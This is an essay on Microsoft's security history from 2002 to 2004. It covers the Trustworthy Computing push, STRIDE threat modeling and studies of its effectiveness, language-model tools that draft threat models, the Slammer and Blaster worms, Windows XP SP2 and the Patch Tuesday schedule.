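The teams for Visual Studio .NET, SQL Server, Exchange, Commerce Server and Office held their own pushes of one to two months, mostly in the spring and early summer. Lipner already saw the late timing of the Windows push as a weakness, because designs are hardest to change late in development. He wanted threat modeling to start earlier in the next version. *Inside the Windows Security Push* (Lipner and Howard, 2023) traces how the Windows push led to the Security Development Lifecycle, which built security work into the normal development process.

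### Why Microsoft changed

Damage to Microsoft's reputation explains why Gates sent the memo soon after Nimda and the XP flaw. He wrote that a flaw in a single product affected customers' view of the whole company. But a bad reputation alone had not hurt Microsoft much before, and customers did not ask for a halt in development. When executives asked customers which security problem to fix first, they consistently named the handling of patches, according to the company's report on the initiative's first year. Microsoft could have met that demand with better update tools, without changing how it wrote software.

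Microsoft's wish to sell .NET is the best-supported motive. Gates put it at the start of a memo to his own staff, though he must have known that a message to some 50,000 people could leak. Mundie gave the same reason in March, saying that without trust, people would not buy Microsoft's products or subscribe to its services. Outsiders agreed, including Chris Wysopal of the security firm @Stake, who said in *Security gurus welcome Microsoft's goal* (Lemos, 2002) that .NET could not succeed without more secure software. Microsoft's position on the desktop did little to help it sell .NET, because a company with no alternative to Windows could still refuse to trust Microsoft with its customers' data.

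There is little direct evidence that competition from Linux, the free operating system, drove the decision. Gates mentioned Linux only in a list of systems with security problems, and Howard and Lipner did not cite it in their recollections. Competition in web servers is a more likely explanation. Schneier partly credited Gartner's advice to leave IIS, and Howard recalled that Code Red and Nimda had made some customers reconsider using it. Apache often ran on Linux, so the two kinds of competition overlapped.

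Schneier also suspected that Gates wanted to avoid legal liability. He argued that a tire maker had to answer for a defective tire while Microsoft could ship a defective operating system without consequence, and that more and more experts wanted this to end. Mundie called liability "certainly a risk" and warned that it could greatly slow innovation, but eWeek had asked him about the next 10 to 20 years. A threat that distant hardly explains why 8,500 people had to stop work in February. Microsoft did not reach its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission over the security and privacy of Passport, its online login service, until August 2002.

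The last explanation is that the staff were ready. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner (2019) traced the change to the Secure Windows Initiative team in late 2001. Lipner and Howard had reason to emphasize their own group's part, but the schedule supports their account. Training for the whole division began within two weeks of the memo, which would have been impossible without the book, the experience of the .NET halt and a plan that managers had already approved. Those preparations help explain why Microsoft chose a halt and could act so quickly, but they explain less well why Gates wanted a change.

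Microsoft had no serious rival on the desktop, so it could have ignored much of this pressure there for years, and it could already point critics to its October program. It had less freedom in web servers and online services, where customers could choose a rival or not sign up. Even there, nothing forced Microsoft to stop Windows development for two months. A dominant vendor without a prepared security team might well have settled for better patches.

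## STRIDE and threat modeling as a routine design step, from 1999

The Windows teams began their 2002 push with threat modeling. Microsoft had had a written method for this since April 1, 1999, when two of its engineers published a short paper, *The threats to our products*, in an internal journal. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) sorted threats into six kinds, whose initials spell STRIDE, and asked every product team to look for them during design.

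Security analysis was then mostly a job for specialists. At about the same time, Shostack, who later helped draw up the 2002 tests of Microsoft's sincerity and then joined the company, wrote a paper on smart cards with Schneier. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, he recalled the paper's attitude as that of experts who had thought hard about a problem and wanted to share their results. Kohnfelder and Garg instead gave product teams a list so that the teams could do the thinking themselves.

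### The six threats

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as anything that might happen to a system and have an undesirable effect. They distinguished it from the vulnerability that makes it possible and the attack that carries it out. If a program sends passwords over a network, the threat is that a stranger could learn one, the vulnerability is the lack of encryption, and the attack is eavesdropping.

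Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have. This table shows the pairings from *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for outside developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, and adds typical countermeasures in the last column.

| Threat | What happens | Property violated | Typical countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user, program or website | Authentication | Passwords plus a second proof of identity; certificates for servers |
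| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Access controls; digital signatures |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | Protected logs; signed messages |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | Confidentiality | Encryption; access controls |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system slow or unavailable | Availability | Limits on requests; spare capacity |
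| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorization | Permission checks; programs that run with few rights |

The STRIDE categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg listed buffer overflows under four of the six, since an overflow can corrupt data, leak it, crash a program or let an attacker take control of it. The overlap does little harm because the list is meant to prompt questions, and a team that puts a threat in the wrong category has still found it. Hernan and colleagues told readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology".

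The 1999 paper also described limits to what design could prevent. A malicious administrator could do almost anything, and some denial-of-service attacks were so hard to prevent that a team could reasonably leave them unaddressed, provided it identified them and gave its reasons.

### The method, applied to a login page

The version that Microsoft taught by 2006 worked roughly as follows:

1. Draw a data flow diagram. Rectangles stand for people and outside systems (external entities), circles for running code (processes), parallel lines for stored data (data stores) and arrows for data in motion (data flows).
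2. Mark the trust boundaries, the dotted lines between parts that have different levels of privilege.
3. Go through the diagram and ask which STRIDE threats apply to each element.
4. Rank the threats, giving most attention to exposed elements and serious harm.
5. Mitigate each threat. In order of preference, the team redesigns the feature so that the threat disappears, uses a standard defense, invents its own defense, or accepts the risk under company policy.
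6. Verify that the diagram matches the finished code and that each defense works.

Errors in the diagram hide threats. Hernan and colleagues warned against diagrams that show a data store nobody reads, or data moving from a person to the disk without passing through a program. Such diagrams omit an element that an attacker could use.

In a web login, for example, a user sends a name and password to the login process (flow 1). The process requests that user's record from a database (flow 2), receives it (flow 3), and sends the user a success or failure message (flow 4). Flows 1 and 4 cross a trust boundary between the user and the process, which exists because the website's owner does not control the user's computer.

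| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the example | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | | 1 | 2 |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 1 | 6 |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | | | | | | 7 | 23 |

The system therefore has 2 + 6 + 3 + 12 = 23 candidate threats. The team checks each one, and many will turn out to be harmless or already covered. For the database, the team asks whether someone could change the stored records, read them, or fill the disk so that the login stops working.

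One candidate is information disclosure on flow 1, since an eavesdropper who reads the password can pose as the user. The standard fix is to accept logins only over an encrypted connection. To test it, a tester records the network traffic while logging in with a known password, then searches the recording for that password. The tester also tries to log in without encryption and checks that the server refuses. This encryption also detects changes made in transit, so it addresses four of the 23 candidates, namely disclosure and tampering on both flows that cross the boundary.

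Another threat is repudiation by the user. Kohnfelder and Garg gave the example of someone trying thousands of passwords on another person's account without leaving a trace. The vulnerability they identified was that failed logins weren't recorded. The fix is to log every attempt with the time, the account and the sender's address, but never the password. The login process should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. To check this, a tester enters three wrong passwords and one right one, looks for four entries in the log, and then tries to delete one with the login process's rights.

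Adding the log changes the diagram, so the team has to continue the analysis. Logs are the exception to the table's third row, because an attacker who deletes log entries can deny the actions those entries recorded. The new data store therefore adds four candidate threats and the flow into it adds three, bringing the total to 30. The team still has to add the person who reads the log to the diagram.

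### Making it work for non-specialists

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, described how the company arrived at this method after a decade of trial and error. Early teams mostly brainstormed, which may suit experts but gives different results each time. The instructions also grew to nine or eleven steps in some versions. One step, "determine threat types", was almost certainly too hard for non-experts and likely to start arguments among experts. Engineers told to "think like an attacker" often did not know how and did not like to admit it. Shostack compared the instruction to telling security experts to think like a professional chef.

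Applying STRIDE to each element solved much of this problem because it gave engineers a definite list to work through. The table of threats came from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, including those reported to the response center. Each X marks a threat that Microsoft tended to see in that type of element, with a focus on the kinds of problem for which it issued updates. Shostack suggested that other organizations might need a different table.

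Most people who did threat modeling had at most two hours of training in it in recent years, and many had picked it up from colleagues. Shostack once met a security team that was fluent in the jargon although no member had taken a class. The training used concrete examples. One chart, which Shostack (2007) shared with outside readers in *STRIDE chart*, illustrated spoofing with someone pretending to be "billg", Gates's user name. In November 2008 Microsoft released a free tool for drawing the diagrams and working through the threats (Microsoft, 2009).

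Microsoft also fitted the results of threat modeling into work that developers already did. Threats went into the bug database and countermeasures became features, so teams could assign and track them like any other bug or feature. Microsoft encouraged engineers to open discussions by asking to see a colleague's threat model, which made it embarrassing not to have a good one. The SDL required teams to model threats during design, both for every new feature and for the whole product, and individuals had to sign off that the models were complete and accurate.

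### Why Microsoft dropped DREAD

In 2002 Microsoft added a scoring system called DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team typically scored a threat from 1 to 10 on each and averaged the results. Shostack objected that the method added up numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgment look like a calculation. One engineer might score the theft of a password database 10 for damage and another 7, and the method gave no way to tell who was right.

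Averaging can also rank threats in the wrong order, even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose stealing the whole database scores 10, 5, 3, 10 and 2, because it would be disastrous but is difficult to do. Locking one customer out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords does little harm but is easy, so it scores 2, 10, 10, 1 and 10. The theft averages 6.0 and the lockout 6.6, so the team would fix the lockout first.

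According to Shostack, people had added DREAD because it seemed obvious that threat modeling needed a way to manage risk, without much thought about its benefits and drawbacks. The four-step method he described in 2008 (diagram, list the threats, mitigate, validate) left out DREAD. Teams still had to set priorities, but they could do so through their ordinary handling of bugs or according to exposure. Hernan and colleagues, for example, advised spending more effort on a data flow from the internet than on one inside the server.

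### Does it find the threats that matter?

In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) reported a consensus within Microsoft's security team that threat modeling was the highest-priority part of the SDL, though they called the observations in that part of the paper anecdotal. They argued that bug counts understate its value because a better design prevents flaws that would otherwise have been counted. That is plausible, but it also makes the claim hard to check. Two years later, in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard answered "everything" to the question of which part of the SDL mattered most.

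Howard's article also gave an example of a flaw that code review alone would not fully address. In 2007 Microsoft patched a buffer overflow in the Windows server for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Anonymous outsiders could reach the faulty code, which should have been accessible only to administrators. Threat modeling should lead developers to check who can reach the code. But the flaw was present in Windows Server 2003, whose developers had done threat modeling during the push, so the method did not always catch such flaws.

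Other practitioners' reports are equally positive and equally weak as evidence. Hernan and colleagues wrote that threat modeling found a design problem in nearly every case, and a consultant quoted in Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) found insecure design in every customer engagement. Neither compared threat modeling with other ways of reviewing a design, and an experienced consultant would probably find design problems using most methods.

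The first systematic measurements came from KU Leuven, a university in Belgium. For *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years of a course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a system for publishing newspapers online that had no security controls yet. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, far more training than most Microsoft engineers received. Two experts compared the results with the applicable threats in Microsoft's catalog.

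Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team finds. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and recall 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, 16 students analyzed a version with login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76, recall 0.31 and productivity 0.5 threats per hour.

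Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time did not find more, and most students thought the method fairly easy, apparently unaware of how much they had missed. A team with low recall could still have found the worst threats, however, because the catalog gave equal weight to serious and minor ones. The third-year students also wrote better security requirements after the analysis. They had previously assumed that a login existed, but afterward they asked for passwords that were hard to guess and sessions that expired. This is only weak evidence that the method helped, because there were four teams and no control group.

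Later experiments compared two ways of analyzing the diagram, element by element or interaction by interaction (for example, a sensor sending a reading to a server). In a 2018 experiment with 110 students, precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) was 0.62 by element and 0.58 by interaction. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. The students, nearly all working in pairs, had about two hours to analyze a home monitoring system. Precision was lower, at 0.40 by element and 0.43 by interaction, and the pairs found 2.5 and 3.57 correct threats per hour, respectively. Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or productivity between the variants.

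The fall from 0.81 to about 0.4 across the studies does not mean that the method got worse, because the later students worked in smaller teams with much less time, and Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if its description was missing. One pair had 63 threats marked wrong, mostly for reasons like this. The studies mainly measure how beginners perform. Beginners are a fair comparison for engineers with two hours' training, though engineers know their own product far better.

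### Three objections

A common complaint is that STRIDE produces too many trivial threats. The newspaper diagrams in the Leuven study had only 14 elements on average, but applying every question in the catalog to every element gave an average of 214 possible threats. At the students' pace, one analyst would need up to 26 working days to go through the largest diagram. Microsoft responded by treating similar elements as one. In the login example, merging the two flows across the boundary into one, and the two to and from the database into another, cuts the number of possible threats from 23 to 17. But it also obscures the useful fact that the password travels in only one direction.

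Another answer is to consider risk first. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of industry experts six hours to analyze an app that updates vehicle software. One team used a risk-first variant of STRIDE, starting from the most valuable assets and ignoring threats to anything else. It found twice as many high-priority threats as the team using ordinary STRIDE, which found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. But only seven people took part, and the risk-first team had one more member. The result is encouraging for companies that are short of time, though a team that misjudges which assets matter most will overlook threats to the others.

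Diagrams can also become outdated when a developer adds a connection to the code but not to the drawing, so the threat model no longer matches the system. Microsoft asked teams to check the final diagram against the final code, but Shostack wanted tools that could do this automatically and regarded the problem as unsolved, especially for C and C++. The problem has since become more serious because many companies now release software every few days or hours and cannot repeat a long meeting for each release. Teams can partly address this by modeling only what a change affects, such as a new data flow across a trust boundary.

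The most serious objection is that the method still depends on expertise. An engineer using STRIDE knows to consider tampering with a data flow, but not what such tampering looks like. Hernan and colleagues described a company whose sales staff send in their figures over the internet. They needed a detailed checklist before they thought to ask whether a salesperson could submit the same valid report twice and win a trip to Hawaii. Microsoft published such checklists to make up for missing experience, but the Leuven students had them and still overlooked almost two-thirds of the threats. They overlooked the most in denial of service, the category with the longest checklist. The method gives non-specialists a decent start, but a specialist should still review the important models.

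### Attack trees and LINDDUN

Attack trees, which Schneier introduced in 1999, start from the attacker's goal instead of the system. For the login page, the goal at the root might be to enter someone else's account. The branches below it are alternative ways to do so, such as guessing, stealing or resetting the password. Some branches require several steps. To reset the password, for example, the attacker must both request a reset and read the victim's e-mail. A tree shows how small weaknesses combine, which a list of threats by element can miss, but it covers only the goals that someone thought of. Attack trees work well with STRIDE, and Microsoft's checklists were trees of ways to carry out each STRIDE threat.

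LINDDUN applies a similar procedure to privacy. It stands for linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation is a goal in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN, because a whistleblower or a voter may need to be able to deny an action. The login log in the example above protects the website's owner by making actions hard to deny, which could harm such a user. A team that handles sensitive personal data therefore needs both lists and has to decide how long to keep its logs.

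### Language models that draft threat models

Language models might reduce the labor and expertise that threat modeling requires. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, proposed a tool that would draft a threat model and update it as the software changed. A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They used two applications deliberately built with known flaws, which gave them a better standard for judging the results than another expert's opinion. They gave the same diagrams to their tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's free tool, which applies fixed rules.

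| Application | Known flaws | GPT-5 tool | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud application | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Bank, diagram and description only | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| Bank, two runs with more documents, combined | 63 | 58 | – |

Ten of the bank's flaws were in an AI customer service feature, and Microsoft's tool missed them all. Of the remaining 53 flaws, the combined runs found 48 and Microsoft's tool found 35. The test did not count false alarms, so a tool that produced a very long list would have done well. The model might also have seen the applications in training, although Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names. Even so, the lead on ordinary flaws is large, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

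Small models are much less dependable. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked eight small open models to assign STRIDE categories to six threats to 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but none was reliable, and extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. The study tested only a few threats, and it provides little evidence about what frontier models can do.

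*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that addresses stale diagrams more directly by starting from the code. Its language-model agents read an application's code, describe its parts, list threats, build an attack tree for each and suggest defenses. Across seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with review by human experts, scored the threats, trees and defenses at 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system was much worse at matching attack steps to a public catalog of known techniques, with only 29 percent of its matches defensible. Asking the same language model to do the matching in a single request raised that to 63 percent, so the weak point was the separate matching program. The agents can stop at three points for an expert to correct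 their work, and Leo and colleagues still want an expert to review the results before anyone relies on them.

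## 2003 and 2004: Slammer, Blaster and the rebuilding of Windows XP

The security push and the new threat models mostly improved products that Microsoft had not yet released. Customers were still running the older ones, and in 2003 two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through them.

### Slammer

In July 2002 David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software found a buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program. MSDE, a smaller version that other software makers built into their products, had the same flaw. Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Six months later, on January 25, 2003, someone released a worm that exploited the flaw.

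The worm, known as Slammer or Sapphire, fitted into a single 404-byte packet (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Code Red took about 4,000 bytes and Nimda 60,000. Slammer used UDP, which lets a machine send a packet without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send itself. When Slammer's packet reached a vulnerable server, it overflowed the buffer, and the server began sending copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 packets a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

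These numbers roughly account for how fast the worm grew. In the growth model that Staniford and others had used for Code Red, each infected machine finds new victims at a rate equal to the number of addresses it tries per second, multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines out of 4.3 billion possible addresses. So each copy found 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07, new victims per second, and the number of infected machines should have doubled about every ten seconds. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, for the first minute. This growth was more than 100 times as fast as Code Red's.

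Doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have grown from one machine to 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. It took up to ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines because it ran out of bandwidth. After about three minutes, its copies were sending a combined 55 million packets a second. At the early average rate per machine, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million. But infected machines on the same network shared a connection that was already full, so each newly infected machine added little to the total.

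At 55 million packets a second, Slammer sent as many packets as there are IPv4 addresses every 78 seconds. Because it chose addresses at random, it tried some repeatedly and missed others, so reaching 90 percent of them at that rate would have taken about three minutes. Overloaded networks that let few packets through probably account for much of the remaining delay.

Slammer destroyed no data, but its traffic led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines. Many network operators blocked the port that the worm used within an hour, which was easy because hardly any important traffic needed it, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could.

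Slammer also hit Microsoft's own network. At about 10 p.m. on Friday, Seattle time, rising traffic slowed nearly all internal services to a crawl, according to memos published in The Register's *MS struggles to contain the Slammer worm*. At five the next morning, engineers were still working out which patch would fully protect the servers. Later that morning, the IT department asked colleagues to shut down every database server they could spare. A Microsoft spokesman admitted that some administrators "didn't get around to" installing the patch, as InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003) reported. Schneier told the reporter that Microsoft had been blaming customers for not doing what it could not do itself. The SQL Server patches were also difficult to install, and after the outbreak Microsoft (2003) reissued the latest one with an installer.

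The SQL Server team had held a security push in 2002. The resulting update, Service Pack 3, protected against Slammer, but Microsoft had released it only on the Monday before the outbreak, and few companies could test and install a database update in four days. Cherry (2003) argued in *Slammer Worm* that Code Red had forced the Windows group to change and Slammer was now doing the same to the SQL Server team, so customers might reasonably fear that every product group would need its own crisis before it changed.

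### Blaster

Remote Procedure Call (RPC) is the part of Windows that lets a program on one machine request a service from a program on another. On July 16, 2003, Microsoft patched a buffer overflow in RPC that let an outsider take complete control of the machine. At least three groups published exploit code within a week, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). The Blaster worm, which reused some of this code, appeared on August 11, 26 days after the patch.

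A PC infected with Blaster sent an oversized RPC request to addresses in order, 20 at a time. If the attack worked, it opened a back door through which the infected PC made the victim download and run the worm. The number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes at first, far more slowly than Slammer's. But RPC ran on ordinary home and office PCs, so Blaster had many more potential victims. Researchers monitoring one 256th of the internet's addresses saw about 106,000 infected machines on the worst day, while Microsoft reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004 alone. The gap is hard to explain, though firewalls could have hidden many infected PCs from the monitors.

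Blaster's author also programmed it to begin flooding the Windows Update website, where customers would go for the patch, on August 16. The worm targeted an old address that only redirected visitors to the real site. Microsoft withdrew that address, and the attack failed.

The flaw Blaster exploited was more embarrassing than Slammer's because the security push had missed it in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through the push. Berniker (2003), in *Worm Blasts Windows Users Worldwide*, noted that the press had publicized it in July as the new system's first "critical" vulnerability.

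Blaster nevertheless did not infect Windows Server 2003. Howard explained in Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* that the /GS check detected the overflow and Windows shut down the RPC service before the worm could take over. This is good evidence that the check worked as intended, though Blaster was not a hard test of it. The worm's author had built it only for Windows 2000 and XP, and an exploit usually needs a return address that suits the version it attacks. Without the check, a Server 2003 machine might have crashed rather than been infected.

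### Two lessons

In October 2003, Steve Ballmer told Microsoft's business partners that security was a crisis (*Remarks by Steve Ballmer, CEO, Microsoft Corporation*, 2003). Customers had complained that they "can't keep up with new patches", and they had less and less time to install them because attackers studied each patch to find the flaw it repaired. Ballmer said that Nimda had appeared 331 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, while Blaster had appeared 25 days after its patch. He said Microsoft would release patches monthly and make them smaller and easier to undo.

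Better patching alone would not be enough. Ballmer said that even if Microsoft fixed every vulnerability the next day, there would still be 600 million computers, many of them running old versions. Windows therefore had to resist attack "even if patches do not yet exist or have not been installed" (Microsoft, 2003). Ballmer wanted customers to be able to install seven out of ten patches at their convenience, within a month or so, instead of at once.

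Slammer and Blaster supported the first lesson more directly than the second, since both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. But Microsoft had missed the RPC flaw in its most thorough search, so there were surely others that nobody had found. A barrier in front of the faulty code would also protect a customer whether the patch was missing, late or not yet written.

### Windows XP Service Pack 2

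Microsoft put these barriers into Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update for Windows XP that it finished in August 2004. XP already had a firewall, but it was off by default. Todd Wanke, who ran the project, told Paul Thurrott in an interview for *Programming Windows* that the original plan was only to switch it on. Wanke expected the work to take three months, but it took over a year.

The project grew partly because early tests showed that the firewall interfered with existing programs. Wanke's team also invited the whole Windows division to propose security features, and the next day's meeting was standing room only. Many teams brought forward changes they had planned for the next version of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Windows XP SP2 RC1 Preview*. Allchin settled the argument about how much disruption to accept. "If we're going to break everything, let's break everything once," he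 said, as a colleague recalled in Microsoft's *WinXP SP2* (2005).

*Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) and the more detailed *Part 2* describe the main changes. SP2 included the patch for Blaster, so the last column of this table covers a similar attack on an undiscovered flaw.

| Change | How it works | Effect on an attack like Blaster |
|---|---|---|
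| Firewall on by default | Windows blocks connections that the PC did not ask for | The request never reaches the faulty code |
| Limits on remote requests | Windows refuses many requests from users who have not logged in | An anonymous attacker may not reach the code |
| Fewer rights for RPC | Most of the service runs under an account with few privileges | A successful attacker controls less of the machine |
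| Recompiled core components | The latest /GS check detects many overflows | The service stops before it runs the attacker's code |
| Data execution prevention | The processor refuses to run instructions stored in memory meant for data | The attacker's instructions do not run |
| Automatic updates | Windows downloads and installs patches by itself | The PC gets the fix soon after its release |

None of these protections was complete. Data execution prevention needed a processor feature that few PCs had in 2004, and it did not stop an attacker from jumping to instructions already in the program. The firewall did not protect users who opened a malicious e-mail attachment, so SP2 also tightened the handling of attachments and of programs that web pages tried to install. But an attacker now had to get past several protections, whereas Blaster had needed only one unchecked buffer.

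SP2 also disabled features that few people used. One was the Messenger service, which displayed short notices sent by other machines on the network. Windows XP had started it automatically, and because it accepted incoming connections, it added to the attack surface.

### Broken programs and a late Windows

The firewall blocked incoming connections from other machines, which many programs rely on. Microsoft published a list of nearly 50 programs that might stop working until the user allowed their connections, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft details XP SP2 conflicts*. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2's Trail of Broken Apps* (2004) reported another list of 38 programs that behaved differently, including Microsoft's own Virtual PC. Security software was also affected, including the corporate editions of Symantec's antivirus program. IBM, which had close to 400,000 desktop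 computers, told its employees not to install SP2 yet. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) recommended installing it but advised users to back up their data first.

The work on SP2 also delayed the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn. Microsoft had once spoken of releasing it in 2004, then moved the date to 2005 and later to 2006. It attributed the last delay to the number of developers SP2 had required, according to MCP Magazine's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004). SP2 may not have been the only cause. Bekker (2004) reported in *Allchin on Longhorn* that Allchin was making two big changes to the Longhorn plan at the same time. Longhorn eventually became Windows Vista, which consumers could buy from January 2007.

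Even if SP2 caused only part of the delay, it was a bigger sacrifice than the 2002 halt, which had improved a product that customers would have to buy. For SP2, Microsoft moved developers from a new version it could sell to an old one it had already sold. The incentives Anderson described would predict the opposite. But Microsoft did this only for recent products, and Windows 2000 users did not get the new protections.

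### Large worms after 2004

Sasser, the last big worm before SP2, appeared at the end of April 2004, 17 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. Microsoft had rehearsed its emergency procedures after Blaster. Wilson (2005), a director at the response center, wrote that recovery took 5 days, compared with 38 for Blaster. Wilson did not define "recovery", and the figures reflect Microsoft's response more than how well Windows resisted the worms.

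A year then passed without another worm of that size. Wilson credited the firewall, better antivirus protection and automatic updates, which 200 million customers were using by then (Naraine, 2005, *Sasser*). Maiffret of eEye disagreed, saying that there had been about five major worms in five years, so one quiet year was not unusual. If such worms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance of a year without one is about 37 percent, which supports his point. Maiffret also expected fewer worms for a reason unrelated to Microsoft. He said criminals who want to use a flaw quietly do not want an outbreak that makes everybody install the patch.

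Microsoft's other evidence has similar weaknesses. According to Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?*, the company reported that SP2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely than users of earlier versions of XP to be infected by some of the most common malicious programs. But people who install a major security update are probably more careful in other ways. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported few detections of Blaster and Sasser on SP2 machines, but that is to be expected because SP2 contained the patches for both.

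The Zotob worm of August 2005 provides a better comparison because it exploited a new flaw. It spread through companies that still ran Windows 2000 but not among the general public, most of whom had XP. A Microsoft manager told eWeek that Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 1 had also escaped the worm because of changes Microsoft had made.

Large worms became rarer after that but did not disappear. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released an emergency patch for the flaw it exploited. The XP firewall could block its attack over the network, but many organizations had opened the necessary port to share files, and the worm also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. In May 2017 WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Microsoft had patched the flaw for supported versions of Windows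 two months earlier, and most of the victims were running Windows 7 without the patch.

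## Patch Tuesday: monthly security updates since October 2003

On October 9, 2003, two months after the Blaster worm, Steve Ballmer promised that Microsoft would release patches at most once a month, except in emergencies. Microsoft had been releasing them on Wednesday evenings, skipping weeks when it had nothing ready and releasing urgent patches on other days. *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches* (Naraine, 2003) quotes Ballmer as saying that customers felt they had to "drop everything and deploy every patch at all times".

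The first monthly release still came on a Wednesday, October 15, with seven bulletins, five of them critical. Bekker (2003) noted in *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin* that the last regular release had been five weeks earlier and that Microsoft had apparently been saving up patches. Microsoft then moved its releases to the second Tuesday of each month, which administrators soon called Patch Tuesday.

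A fixed monthly date lets a company reserve test machines, warn its staff about downtime, and install several patches with a single restart. Without one, administrators have to keep people free every week in case a patch arrives. Releasing patches on a Tuesday also leaves most of the working week for repairing whatever breaks. RCPmag's *Ballmer Speech Short on New Approaches* (2003) called the move to monthly updates a minor tweak, since Microsoft often went several weeks without a patch anyway. Microsoft's *10 Years of Update Tuesdays* (2013) described patch timing as customers' number one request.

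Ballmer also promised to make each round of patching less work. Microsoft had 68 different patching systems, which he admitted was "a little extreme". For products from Windows 2000 on, Microsoft planned to cut installers to two and restarts by 30 percent.

The schedule has hardly changed since. Microsoft publishes its Windows updates at about 10 a.m. Pacific time on the second Tuesday of the month. The updates are cumulative and contain all the earlier fixes, so a machine that missed three months needs only the latest one. On the fourth Tuesday, companies can try the next month's nonsecurity changes in an optional preview. Microsoft releases "out-of-band" updates between these dates when a vulnerability or a widespread fault can't wait. On October 25, 2026, for example, it patched a critical buffer overflow in .NET that anonymous attackers could reach, according to *Microsoft Issues Emergency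 Patch Update for Critical .NET Buffer Overflow Flaw* (Coker, 2026).

### How often to patch: an illustration

A simple model shows why a company would want neither daily nor yearly updates. Suppose each round of updating costs *C*, flaws arrive at a rate of *r* a day, and each flaw that is waiting for the next round costs *h* a day in expected harm. If rounds are *T* days apart, a flaw waits *T*/2 days on average, so the total cost per day is

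C/T + r h T/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of each round over more days but leaves flaws open for longer. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + r h/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(r h))

With invented figures of $45,000 per round of patches, one new flaw a day, and $100 of harm a day from each unpatched flaw, the best interval between rounds is 30 days. With ten times as many flaws, it falls to about 9.5 days, because the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flaws.

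| Days between rounds | Daily cost, 1 flaw a day | Daily cost, 10 flaws a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3,000 | $16,500 |
| 9.5 | $5,200 | $9,500 |
| 7 | $6,800 | $9,900 |

With ten flaws a day, a company that kept to its monthly schedule would pay about 74 percent more than necessary, compared with only 5 percent more on a weekly schedule.

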